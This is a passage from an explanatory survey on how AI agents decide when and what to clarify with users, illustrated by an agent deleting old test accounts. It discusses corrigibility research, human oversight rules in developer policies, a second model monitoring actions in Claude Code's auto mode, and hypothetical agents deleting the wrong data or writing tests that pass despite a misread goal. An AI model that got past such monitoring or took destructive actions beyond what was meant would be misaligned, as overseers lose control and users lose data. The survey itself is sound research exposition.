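The argument is about machines far more powerful than an account-deleting agent, but its condition also matters in ordinary use. An assistant can ask about the right goal only if it has considered that goal, and practical systems consider only a few. To make an agent accept correction, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) therefore puts safety in separate objectives that take priority over the task, rather than relying on uncertainty. It proves that an agent maximising a single reward cannot meet five standard criteria for accepting correction across a broad class of problems.

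### Estimating the value of a question

Unlike the deletion example, a real request doesn't come with a list of possible readings and their payoffs. REVOIR, a method from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, has a language model estimate both. In their question-answering experiments, the model writes five guesses about what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then proposes five questions, predicts how the user would answer each one under each guess, and estimates how good its eventual response would be. It subtracts a penalty for long messages and asks the best question only if doing so scores higher than responding immediately.

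One test used household tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as making an omelette for someone who prefers non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, while a model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked. These REVOIR results come from a version that had seen examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, it satisfied about 50%.

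The second test used ambiguous factual questions, and the gains were smaller. With a small Llama model, answers scored 0.49 out of 1 without clarification and up to 0.55 with REVOIR. A model that had seen the correct answer and rephrased it scored only 0.62, so there was limited room to improve. A simpler method that drafted 20 responses and took a vote scored 0.56, but needed more computation.

The researchers also tried a version that asks whatever would most reduce its uncertainty about the user's intent. It asked up to nine questions without reaching 0.54. An agent built this way might ask whether to delete the accounts alphabetically or by date, even though the answer makes no difference. Extra reasoning time didn't improve judgement about asking either. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when allowed to reason for longer in a standard agent set-up.

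Sometimes a correction can replace a question. When users could correct a poor answer, REVOIR asked less, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. The same reasoning applies to the test accounts. If the accounts are backed up, the administrator always notices a wrong deletion, and the agent then deletes the right accounts, a first mistake ends with 8 points instead of −2. Acting at 80% confidence would then yield 9.6 points on average, more than the 9 for asking. But the calculation changes if the administrator notices the mistake a week later or not at all.

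Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used simulated users throughout. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question whose answer becomes useful only after a second question.

### Ask the user or check the system?

The user may not be the best source of a missing fact. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline customer who wants a later flight. Only the customer can say what "later" means, but the agent can look up the ticket number. The researchers analysed 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a customer-service test for agents, and found that 89.1% of the cases concerned facts about the outside world, such as the state of a booking or the company's rules, while 10.9% concerned what the user wanted. That ratio reflects a test built around databases and written policies, and it doesn't mean that mistakes about the user's wishes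 do less harm.

Their system, PROUR, generates several interpretations of the user's goal and estimates which action the agent would take under each. If the interpretations lead to different actions, it asks the user. If they agree but the agent still doesn't know what to do, it checks the computer system it is working on. To separate the two cases, PROUR splits the entropy (uncertainty) of the next action into the part due to disagreement between interpretations and the average uncertainty that remains within each interpretation. Suppose one interpretation clearly means deleting every test account and an equally likely one clearly means deleting only the idle ones. All the uncertainty comes from the goal, so the administrator has to settle it. If the agent can't tell under either interpretation whether a script uses an account, the answer is in the computer system's logs. PROUR settles doubts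 about the goal first, because the goal determines which facts matter.

With a small Qwen model as the agent, PROUR completed 28.2% of the retail and airline tasks, compared with 23.6% for the best earlier method and 17.4% for the agent alone. A version that could only question the user completed 25.2%, and one that could only check the system completed 22.9%. The version that only checked the system did slightly better than the full PROUR on the 50 airline tasks, but worse than the agent alone on the retail tasks. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, PROUR raised the success rate from 37.1% to 48.2%.

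PROUR compares uncertainty with fixed thresholds, so it would be as likely to ask about a deletion with a backup as about one without. REVOIR considers the consequences but asks only the user. An agent deleting accounts would need to combine the two approaches, by checking the logs first and then asking the administrator if the remaining uncertainty could lead to a serious enough mistake.

### What developers tell their models

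In its current constitution for Claude, which Fortune (2026) reported on in January, Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules. Askell and Carlsmith make an exception for errors severe enough that people need to be able to predict what the model will do. Deleting data without a backup seems a good candidate for a fixed rule. In the worked example, always asking first would lose at most 1 point per task, and the agent wouldn't have to distinguish 97% confidence from 99%.

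In a post about building trustworthy agents, Anthropic says that it trains Claude on ambiguous scenarios and reinforces pausing over assuming. It wants Claude to look up what it can and ask about preferences that only the user can settle, a distinction close to Li and colleagues'. The post quotes Claude's constitution as favouring "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. Anthropic also reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. It presents this as a sign that the training has an effect, but it doesn't compare Claude with a model that lacks the training or show whether Claude asked at the right moments.

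Under the constitution, Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning, because training may have left it with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. This partly answers Carey's objection, since an overconfident model is still supposed to stop when the right people tell it to. But Claude has to learn this rule through the same imperfect training, whereas Carey wanted a separate mechanism that engineers could verify.

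In its summary of the February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI says that models should try to find out what the user wants to achieve, clarify assumptions and uncertain details, and offer criticism when it is warranted. Developers and users can override most of that version, so a company running an agent overnight could presumably tell it to state its assumptions and carry on. In the October 2026 revision, OpenAI also asks models to look beyond specific instructions to what people intend.

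In March 2026, OpenAI explained that it wants models to follow a chain of command, consisting of the Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It doesn't want them to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society. Under that arrangement, an agent that discovers the flat licence fee can tell the administrator that deleting accounts won't save any money, but the administrator still decides whether to delete them.

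## How does an assistant find the right question?

An assistant can ask at the right moment and still ask something useless, such as "Could you tell me more?" To find a better question, it can work out what the person might mean and ask about a point on which the possibilities differ. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a procedure for language models in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*. The model drafts candidate solutions and a few candidate questions, then works out what the answer to each question would be if each solution were the right one. It asks the question whose answers divide the solutions most evenly, adds the reply to the request and repeats the process.

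Drafting solutions before asking a question takes extra computation. But the researchers suspect that models are better at solving tasks than at asking about them, because their training text contains few clarifying questions.

### Scoring questions by information

Suppose the agent thinks of four readings of "delete the old test accounts". It can run each one as a database search, without deleting anything, and compare the results. If all four searches return the same accounts, it has nothing to ask about. In this example the results differ and the agent has no reason to prefer any reading, so it gives each one a probability of 25%. It then considers two questions.

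| Accounts to delete | "Could the list include an account that a tester used this morning?" | "Do you want to delete every test account?" |
|---|---|---|
| Every test account | Yes | Yes |
| Those created over a year ago | Yes | No |
| Those with no login for a year | No | No |
| Those whose owners have left the company | No | No |

The *expected information gain* of a question is how much its answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty, averaged over the answers the person might give. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each reading and the unit is the bit. Two equally likely readings carry 1 bit of uncertainty, and four carry 2 bits. For a question q with possible answers a:

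EIG(q) = H(readings) − Σ over a of P(a) × H(readings given a)

The first question splits the readings two and two. Whatever the administrator answers, two equally likely readings remain, so the gain is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The second splits them one and three. A "yes" has a probability of 1/4 and leaves no uncertainty, while a "no" leaves three readings, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The expected remaining uncertainty is 3/4 × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the gain is about 0.81 bits.

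When the readings are equally likely and the answers are truthful, the best yes-or-no question splits the readings in half. A question with more possible answers can provide more information. If the agent listed all four readings and asked the administrator to pick one, it would gain the full 2 bits. But the administrator would have to read and compare every option, which soon becomes impractical as the list grows, so Kobalczyk and colleagues favour questions with few possible answers.

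After the reply, the agent updates its probabilities. If the administrator answers "no" to the first question, the last two readings in the table rise to 50% each and the others drop to zero. If the agent expects the administrator to be wrong one time in ten, the last two readings should rise only to 45% each and the others should keep 5% each. The expected gain of the question then falls from 1 bit to about 0.53. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave wrong answers and "I don't know" out of their model for simplicity.

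### Finding the readings and knowing when to stop

These scores depend on how well the agent's list of readings covers what the person might mean. Kobalczyk and colleagues tested their procedure on a ten-round version of Twenty Questions with animals. Before each question, the model listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far and wrote five possible questions. Choosing the one with the highest expected information gain led to the right animal sooner than letting the model ask directly or pick its own favourite. The researchers had to prompt the model for a diverse list and make it check the list, because it named more animals that contradicted earlier answers as the game went on. The advantage was smaller with GPT-4o-mini than with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Both models are old, so today's models may gain less from the procedure.

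Equal probabilities also worked better than the model's estimate of how likely each animal was. The researchers conclude that a model tends towards certain answers regardless of what the user has in mind. However, they had picked the 15 target animals arbitrarily, so there was no reason to expect the model's estimates to be right. In an office, some meanings of "old" are more common than others, and the agent may have seen the administrator's earlier requests. Equal probabilities are a sensible starting point only when the agent has no such evidence.

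The procedure doesn't determine when the agent has asked enough. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, using puzzles for which they could compute exactly how many facts were missing. In one example, a player knows that an animal can swim and must work out whether it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Learning that it has gills is enough to identify it as the shark, but otherwise the player may also need to know whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers.

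In tests, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash recognised that something was missing but underestimated how much, and often stopped looking too early. In logic puzzles with two missing facts, they underestimated the number of missing facts about four times as often as they overestimated it. Telling them the correct number hardly helped them choose the right facts. A poor first question did less harm than giving up, because models that started badly but kept looking for relevant facts got what they needed almost as often as those that started well.

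### Information that doesn't change the decision

A less informative question is sometimes more useful. Suppose the last three readings in the table select the same accounts in this company's database. The agent then only has to choose between deleting everything and deleting that shorter list. The second question always settles this, but the first settles it only if the answer is "no".

In the earlier example, deleting the right accounts earned 10 points, deleting the wrong ones without a backup lost 40, and doing nothing scored 0. The second question leads to 10 points, before subtracting any points lost by asking. The first leads to only 5 on average, because after a "yes" the agent still has an even chance of being wrong, so it should leave the accounts alone. The agent can correct the ranking by merging readings that lead to the same action before it scores the questions. The second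 question then scores 0.81 bits and the first only about 0.31.

*CLEAT* constructs a case in which information gain and value of information favor different questions. In a version adapted to the test accounts, the agent doesn't know whether to delete all of them or only the idle ones, or which of eight colleagues asked for the clean-up. If all the possibilities are equally likely, asking about the colleague gains 3 bits but leaves the agent with a 50% chance of deleting the right accounts. Asking which accounts to delete gains only 1 bit but makes success certain. Value of information, which measures how much an answer improves the expected result, correctly favors the second question. However, it requires the agent to estimate how good or bad each outcome would be, whereas information gain only requires it to predict answers and count them.

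### Questions in the form of examples

People often find it easier to judge an example than to give a definition. The agent could ask whether to delete an account that is three years old but that a tester used this morning. This question splits the four readings the same way as the first question in the table. Researchers have developed this idea furthest in programming, where a computer can run several candidate programs and find an input on which they disagree.

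*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) detects ambiguous requests by having a model write several programs for the same request and running them all on the same inputs. To get many inputs, it alters a few that the model wrote, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. If the outputs differ, as they might when a request to sort a list doesn't specify ascending or descending order, ClarifyGPT treats the request as ambiguous. The model then compares the programs and writes a question in ordinary language. When ten participants answered these questions, the share of GPT-4's programs that passed all their tests rose from 71% to 81% on a set of short Python tasks.

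TiCoder, which dates back to *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), shows the user the example itself. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a user who requests a program to find the shared elements of two lists. TiCoder asks whether the lists [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. If the user says no, it discards every program that keeps duplicates. To choose which test to show, TiCoder runs each one on all the candidate programs, counts how many pass and how many fail, and divides the smaller number by the larger. An even split scores 1 and a test that every program passes scores 0, so TiCoder also favours questions that split the candidates in half.

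*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 15 programmers tried to pick the correct program from five suggestions. They succeeded 40% of the time without the paper's tool, TiCoder, and 84% of the time when they first judged whether two tests should pass. When they had to supply the expected outputs themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement over working without TiCoder. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 for the list [1,2,4,6] correctly approved it, but half of those who had to fill in the answer wrote 3.

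The researchers warn that people might also approve a wrong test. If they do, TiCoder discards every correct program, so people need a way to skip a test they are unsure about. The study used tests that the researchers had checked in advance, each of which removed one or two faulty programs. It therefore shows how much good tests help, but not how often a model generates them.

A user's answer about one example also doesn't reveal the reason for it. An administrator who says no to deleting one account may be thinking of the tester who used it this morning, or may know that the payment scripts depend on it. Socrates, the system in *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), lets users choose between descriptions of how a program should behave instead of judging single inputs. Users answered more accurately this way, and the system found the intended program more often.

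Disagreement between programs is an imperfect sign of ambiguity. A model can write conflicting programs for a clear request because it makes mistakes, and its programs can all agree because they share a misreading. Still, *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that ambiguous requirements made programs less consistent, both within one model and between models, and recommends clarifying the request when the programs diverge significantly. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) tests directly whether models ask about the right thing by deleting details from clear programming problems. Its 419 tasks come with questions and answers about the missing details, so an evaluator can check whether a model asks about them and whether it can use the answers.

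### Training models to ask

Generating and comparing many solutions before every question is slow, so researchers also train models to produce good questions directly. The simplest way is to give them examples to imitate. In *Tell Me More!*, Qian, He and colleagues (2024) collected 1,261 training tasks, such as finding the best yoga class "in my city", and listed the details missing from each vague one. They rated these details by importance, with the city ranked above what the person means by "best". They then used two copies of GPT-4 to simulate conversations in which an assistant asked one question at a time and suggested possible answers.

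A small Mistral model trained on these conversations correctly judged whether a request was vague in over 85% of test tasks. However, 95 of the 108 test tasks were vague, so a model that called every request vague would have scored 88%. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) also used examples to train a model to ask about programming problems that were ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent.

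Imitation teaches a model what clarifying questions look like, but not whether they help. *CLEAT* describes two earlier methods that scored a reply by what happened after it. Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi simulated the next turns of a conversation to decide which of several replies a model should learn to prefer. *CollabLLM*, by Shirley Wu and colleagues, included later turns in the reward, so a question that delays the answer can still earn credit if it improves the conversation.

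The three newer methods below use reinforcement learning. The model generates several continuations of the same conversation, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the higher-scoring ones. The methods differ mainly in how they score a question.

### Rewards for information

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small "clarifier" that follows an agent's work and can question the user after each action. Its reward is the increase in the probability that the model gives to a written statement of the user's true goal:

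R = (1/L) × [log P(G* | x, Q, A) − log P(G* | x)]

Here G* is the true goal, L is its length in word pieces, x is everything that has happened so far, Q is the question and A is the answer. Staying silent earns a reward of 0, and a question that makes the true goal seem less likely earns a negative reward. In training, the simulated user gives a detail only if the clarifier asks for it specifically. If the user had volunteered details, vague questions would have earned rewards too.

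Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on 500 retail cases from τ-bench, the customer-service test mentioned earlier, and tested it on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. It raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3% and asked 1.2 questions per task. A larger clarifier without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and the average success rate was 23.0%.

Subtracting the model's earlier belief was essential. One of the agents succeeded 15.4% of the time without a clarifier, 12.8% with a clarifier rewarded only for the probability after the answer, and 17.8% with one trained on the full reward. Even when given the user's complete goal at the start, that agent succeeded only 18% of the time, so questions could not have prevented most of its failures. In another test, raising the limit on the number of questions helped only up to a moderate level, after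 which success levelled off or fell.

The main weakness is that training requires a written version of the true goal, which real users usually can't provide. The reward also covers the whole goal, including details that don't affect what the agent does. And because the model being trained also calculates the reward, the standard shifts as the model learns.

CIGAsk, a method from Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, avoids this last problem by scoring questions with a copy of the model that never changes. It compares the same conversation with and without the user's reply, which is why its first reward is called *counterfactual information gain*:

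IG = log P(y* | conversation with the reply) − log P(y* | conversation without the reply)

P is the frozen copy's probability and y* is the correct final answer. The model can't learn to ask from this reward if it never tries a question, so CIGAsk adds a second reward for *when* to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for failing to. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request, and gets nothing extra for answering one directly. The accuracy of the final answer also counts.

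CIGAsk was trained and tested on three sets of questions, about financial tables, text passages and general knowledge. In one financial example, a user asks for an "operating loss carryforward" without saying they mean the 2019 figure. A model that relies on prompting alone asks for "more context", receives the same question again and wrongly answers 131,028. CIGAsk asks which period the user means and correctly answers 73,260.

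On the financial questions, CIGAsk's answers scored 0.795 out of 1 for overlap with the correct ones, compared with 0.581 for the same 7-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. The earlier model never asked for clarification, while CIGAsk did so on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. When trained without the reward for when to ask, it asked on only 17% of the ambiguous ones. When trained without the information reward, it still asked often, but its answers after asking were less accurate. Replacing the frozen copy with the changing model lowered the overall score to 0.607.

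CIGAsk asks about 26% of clear questions, and because only about 16% of the questions in this set are ambiguous, most of its requests for clarification would be unnecessary. Out of 100 questions, it would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. With Gemma-2-9B as the starting model, the rate on clear questions was only 3%, so the method doesn't always cause this problem. But the method needs training data that labels which requests are ambiguous and gives the right answers, and it needs a reliable simulated user. When Li and colleagues switched to a weak simulator that gave the intended answer in only one of eight cases they checked, the score fell to 0.677.

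### Rewards for a better result

*CLEAT* measures how much a question improves the result of the task. Starting from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal, it runs the agent several times with the question and several times without it. The question's value is the difference between the average scores. If two runs with the question score 9 each and two without it score 10 and −40, the question is worth 9 − (−15) = 24 points. The agent can still ask questions in the runs without it, so a question has little value if the agent would have asked it anyway. A question also has no value if the agent ignores the answer, whereas the classical value of information assumes that the agent makes the best possible use of the answer.

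A second, smaller component, the controller, learns to predict these differences. When the system is in use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is above zero. The values change during training as the agent gets better at using answers or at managing without them, so *CLEAT* keeps measuring the values. When the researchers stopped updating the controller early in training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

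With a Qwen3-4B model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings tested, which included travel planning, customer service and requests with false premises. Its lead varied widely. In travel planning, CLEAT succeeded 63.7% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the next-best method and 43.8% for a model trained with Deng and colleagues' reward. In telecom support, it scored 24.9% against 24.2%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. On Qian and colleagues' test of recognising vague requests, it beat the next-best method by 84% to 77%, but a model that always asked would have scored 88%.

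The researchers also tried information gain as a way to choose which questions to explore during training. It did worse than predicted value in all six settings they compared, and worse than no guidance in airline and telecom support. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task itself.

CLEAT still leaves many gaps unresolved. On one set of requests with missing information, it gave the right answer 48% of the time but resolved every missing point in only 35% of tasks. The controller can choose only from a list of topics produced by a separate, fixed component, so if that component misses a topic, the agent has to identify it without the controller's help. Training CLEAT also requires returning to the same moment repeatedly with a user whose goal stays the same. This is possible with a simulated user, but a real administrator would remember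 the previous question and might have changed their mind because of it.

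## How can a person check what the assistant has understood?

After answering a clarifying question, an administrator still can't see how the agent interpreted the answer. For example, they may not know that it will measure "unused" by logins. To check this before the agent acts, they need to see the goal it inferred in some form. The agent can describe the goal, preview its plan, list the requirements it has gathered, or produce a trial result, but each of these leaves out something that another would show.

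### Restating the goal

A restatement takes the least effort to read, but it is almost useless if it repeats the vague word "old". A definition such as "no login for twelve months" gives the administrator something to dispute, but it doesn't show which accounts fit or mention the payment scripts. The administrator in the earlier example happened to think of the scripts, but someone busier might have approved the definition without thinking of them.

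The administrator can check a list of the accounts that the agent will delete without interpreting the ambiguous phrase, because each account is either on the list or not. Seeing "payments-nightly-3" there should remind the administrator of that account. But the list doesn't show the rule that the agent used. If every account on it is both unused and several years old, the administrator can't tell whether the agent selected by last login or by creation date, and the two rules could pick different accounts next month. The list also leaves out the accounts that the agent plans to keep, so the administrator won't see a forgotten test account that lacks the tag.

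The agent could therefore state its rule in one sentence, then give the number of accounts and the full list. The doubtful cases could go at the top, since few administrators will check 400 names but they might check ten. The agent can find these cases by searching the database under several readings of the request, as in the previous section, and picking out the accounts that match some readings but not others.

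### Previewing the plan

A plan preview shows details that a restatement leaves out, such as that the agent would make the backup only after the deletion. But it's hard to infer the goal from the steps. If a person asks the agent to delete old accounts, the step "Delete the accounts found by the search" doesn't show what the agent took "old" to mean unless the preview includes the search or its results.

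An experiment with simulated robots shows that people may learn little from plans alone. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which a human commander sends three robot scouts across a map of 400 hidden tiles. On the way to the far corner, the scouts can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore the map or collect gold bricks. Only the commander is told how important each goal is, as a percentage, so the scouts have to infer the percentages from the commander's reactions to their plans.

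In each round of communication, every scout proposes a route, and the commander accepts or rejects each one. If the commander rejects a route, the scout revises its estimate and chooses another without asking for approval. If it kept proposing routes until one was accepted, the commander would in effect be controlling it directly.

The scouts start by giving each goal a weight of 25%. They assume that the commander is more likely to accept a route if plans that include it are worth more than plans that don't:

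P(accept) = e^(βA) / (e^(βA) + e^(βB))

A is the value of the plans with the route, B is the value of the plans without it, both under the scouts' current weights, and β is how closely they expect the commander's choices to follow the difference. After the reply, the weight of each goal changes in proportion to

(reply − P(accept)) × (what the route adds for that goal)

where the reply is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose a route saves time but gives up an equal amount of gold. With equal weights, the scouts expect a yes half the time. If the commander says no, the first factor is −0.5, so time loses weight and gold gains it. A reply that the scouts already expected changes very little.

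The scouts also assume that the commander is trying to teach them. The commander can answer three proposals with eight combinations of yes and no. The scouts work out how each combination would have changed their estimate, then move the weights further in the direction that distinguishes the actual reply from the others. They always propose the plan that their current estimate ranks highest, even though a more doubtful one might draw a more informative reply, because Yuan and colleagues wanted the proposals to reveal that estimate to the commander. A question chosen purely for information gain might not do so.

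The analysis covered 135 students in three groups of 45. The scouts learned the same way in every group, and only the explanations differed. The outcome measure was Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Group | Explanation with each route | Scouts' ranking of the goals against the true one (τ) | Commander's grasp of the scouts' priorities | Average game |
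|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes only | None | 0.2 | No improvement during the game | 21 minutes |
| Brief | Its main benefit, such as saving time | 0.4 | Better than routes only by the end | 23 minutes |
| Full | Also what it sacrifices and how the scouts' priorities have changed | 0.5 | Best of the three from halfway | 32 minutes |

Ignoring ties, those values of τ mean the scouts ordered about 60%, 70% and 75% of pairs of goals correctly. People gave more useful feedback when they knew why a scout had proposed a route, and the advantage appeared a quarter of the way through the game. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant here.

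The commanders also used sliders to estimate what the scouts currently believed. Commanders who saw only routes were no better at this after about 15 rounds than near the start. Commanders who got full explanations understood the scouts best, but their scouts learned no more than those in the brief group. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the game may already have used up the commanders' attention, or that eight combinations of yes and no were too coarse to convey what they had understood. The scouts never used the slider answers, so a commander who saw that the scouts overvalued gold could only tell them by rejecting a route.

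Trust in the scouts didn't differ between the groups. The scouts always reached their destination, so the experiment is evidence of better mutual understanding but not of better task performance, which the researchers left to later work. They also excluded 13 students from the analysis as statistical outliers.

### Editing the plan

If people can change the plan directly, they don't have to correct it by approving or refusing actions. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that allows this for a pair of robot arms. The user types a task, such as clearing a table, and a language model turns it into a sequence of actions. Each main action expands into smaller movements, which the user can reorder or adjust. Typed instructions don't suit this kind of work well, because "move the object left" doesn't specify which object, how far or whose left.

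Each of the 35 participants did one of three kitchen tasks three times, with a different version of the interface each time. One version hid the plan, so people could only rephrase their request. Another showed the main steps for viewing only, and the third showed every step and let people edit them. The researchers varied the order of the versions to balance out learning. Participants rated the editable version higher than the one that hid the plan for control (3.50 against 3.15) and transparency (4.77 against 4.34). Ratings of the view-only version didn't differ significantly from those of either of the others.

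Schroder and colleagues conclude that people need both to see the plan and to interact with it. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because people didn't rate the editable version significantly higher than the view-only one. The editable version also showed more detail, so the comparison can't separate the effect of editing from the effect of seeing more. The ratings measure only how much control people felt they had and how transparent the system seemed. Neither task success nor usability differed significantly between versions.

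How people used the plan is more encouraging. One participant used the steps to see where the system had interpreted the request differently, and another found it much easier to enter a position than to describe it. Participants revised their plans 6.9 times on average when they could edit them, compared with 3.7 and 3.8 times in the other versions. But they found the editable version more demanding than the view-only one, with a task-load score of 37.9 against 29.9. The extra load was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest task, where some people saw no need for the controls. An administrator deleting one account would probably see no need for a ten-step preview either.

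Plan Mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, brings the plan preview into everyday use. Anthropic introduced it because people start to pay less attention to repeated permission requests when a task takes dozens of actions. Anthropic wanted them to focus on the overall strategy, where it finds they most want to exercise judgement, rather than on single steps.

According to Anthropic's documentation, in Claude Code's plan mode, Claude reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, but doesn't edit the source code. Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. The user can approve the plan and let Claude work on its own, approve it but review each edit, or keep planning and tell Claude what to change. They can also rewrite the plan in a text editor. For example,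 an administrator could change "no login for a year" to "no login or script activity for a year" without explaining why. xAI's Grok Build offers a similar preview in which users can comment on single lines, and its agent can enter plan mode by itself when a task looks ambiguous.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those requests are for routine commands that should be approved, so the gap doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully. Users may also reject a plan because they thought of something to add, not because Claude misunderstood them. Still, a plan seems to give people more to disagree with than a single command does.

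The approval matters more now that many sessions run in auto mode, in which a second model reviews Claude's actions in place of the user and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond the request. That model might well let through a deletion that fits the wording of the request but not what the administrator meant by "old". In auto mode, Claude Code also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or a skill (a set of saved instructions) calls for them. If a user approves a plan and leaves Claude to carry it out, the preview could be their last chance to correct the goal before the work begins.

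### Editing the requirements

A list of inferred requirements is a middle option between a restatement and a plan. For the test accounts, it might read "tag: test; last login: over 12 months ago; backup: yes; exceptions: none". The administrator can change one entry without changing the others, and the last entry prompts them to think of exceptions. However, the list doesn't show which requirements are missing. If the agent has information only about tags and logins, the list won't include a "used by scripts" entry for the administrator to fill in.

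Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) tested a panel of this kind in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*. A user might start with "an app icon for hiking". The system asks what the main visual element should be and shows pictures of possible answers, such as mountains, boots and trails. It adds each choice to the panel of requirements, where the user can also add or rewrite entries. When the user clicks "Submit", the system turns the panel into a detailed prompt for an image generator.

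The researchers assigned 128 people to either this system or an ordinary prompt box and gave them up to 15 minutes to create an image of their choice. On four questions about how well the system helped them get what they had in mind, ratings totaled 21.8 out of 28 for this system, 19.8% higher than the 18.2 for the prompt box. People with the panel reached a satisfactory image after 4.9 rounds of generation instead of 8.1, and reported no significant difference in workload. The count of rounds presumably excludes the pictures that illustrated the answers, and people answered about ten questions each.

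These ratings again measure perception. With no record of what people had in mind, the researchers couldn't check how closely the images matched it. The prompt-box group had neither the questions nor the panel, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the panel caused the gain. Edits to the panel made up only 13% of people's 1,199 actions. Most of those edits were additions, and 58 changed an existing requirement. People may have changed so few because the system had inferred most requirements correctly, or because they didn't look closely.

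One participant liked being able to see and edit the requirements because "I can understand that the AI has understood what I am asking for". That confidence is justified only if the person notices errors in the panel and the image generator follows it. A few participants still got images with the wrong colours or incorrect small details. Wen and colleagues warn that people may overlook a mistaken assumption if they share it. For example, an administrator who also equates use with logging in will see nothing wrong with the entry about logins.

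People can find many errors when a researcher asks them to look. In *Graphing the Everyday*, Jayasiriwardene, Mountford and colleagues (2026) had 16 participants describe their day to a voice agent that was looking for a good time to suggest a walk. As they talked, the system built a knowledge graph, a diagram linking events, places and free time. Afterwards, the participants inspected the graph, a written summary of it and a diagram of how the agent had steered the conversation.

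Participants found the conversation natural, but some noticed mistakes in the graph that they had missed while speaking. In the interviews, the researchers counted 20 comments about missing information, 20 about events in the wrong order, 16 about wrong times and 12 about duplicates. The graph stored "office" and "workplace" as two places. One participant said they would start studying at 2 p.m., but the graph showed them as free from 2 to 6. Another described coding, a meeting and deployment as parts of one user study, but the system recorded them as unrelated events.

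Thirteen comments treated the remaining errors as tolerable, while 20 proposed ways to fix or prevent them. Five asked for such a view during the conversation, and one participant wanted to edit the structure directly in the chat. The study is qualitative, so these counts show what kinds of errors people can spot, not how often they would spot them unprompted. It also didn't test whether corrections would lead to better-timed walks. The graph could not represent some things that mattered, such as whether someone has the energy to go out during an empty hour.

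Jayasiriwardene and colleagues recommend keeping the graph in the background for everyday users and having the agent check its understanding in short spoken sentences, such as one about when the person usually walks to the station. This takes less effort, but it makes omissions harder to notice. Someone who sees their whole day laid out may notice that dinner is missing, but a question about the walk to the station won't remind them of it.

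### Samples and acceptance tests

A sample output lets the person judge a result instead of a description. Examples include the pictures in Wen and colleagues' system and the simulation in SHRIMP, where users can see whether a bowl dropped at the edge of a bin falls in. Participants ran the simulation between four and eight times on average, depending on the version. Every version included the simulation, so the study doesn't show how much it helped.

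For the test accounts, the agent could run the deletion on a copy of the database, or disable the accounts for a week before deleting them. If the nightly payment check fails during that week, the company discovers a dependency that neither the administrator nor the agent had thought to mention. But a trial shows only what happens under its own conditions, so a script that runs once a quarter would probably not fail within the week. The person also has to know what to look for, and the agent can produce an acceptable result by following the wrong rule.

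An *acceptance test* is a condition that the person approves in advance and that the finished work must meet. The administrator might require that the payment check still runs and that every account used by a tester this month still exists. TiCoder, the tool from the previous section, works this way when it asks whether a program should produce a given output. Unlike a restatement, a test is still useful after the person approves it, because the agent can run it again once the work is done.

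If the agent misreads the request, the tests it writes can contain the same mistake. For example, a test that every account with a recent login still exists would pass even if the agent had deleted every account the scripts need. The administrator should therefore supply at least one test based on what the accounts are for, not on the agent's definition of "unused". Even then, passing the tests proves only that the work meets the conditions they check, as with the key-value store that recomputed its values.

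### Correcting the inference itself

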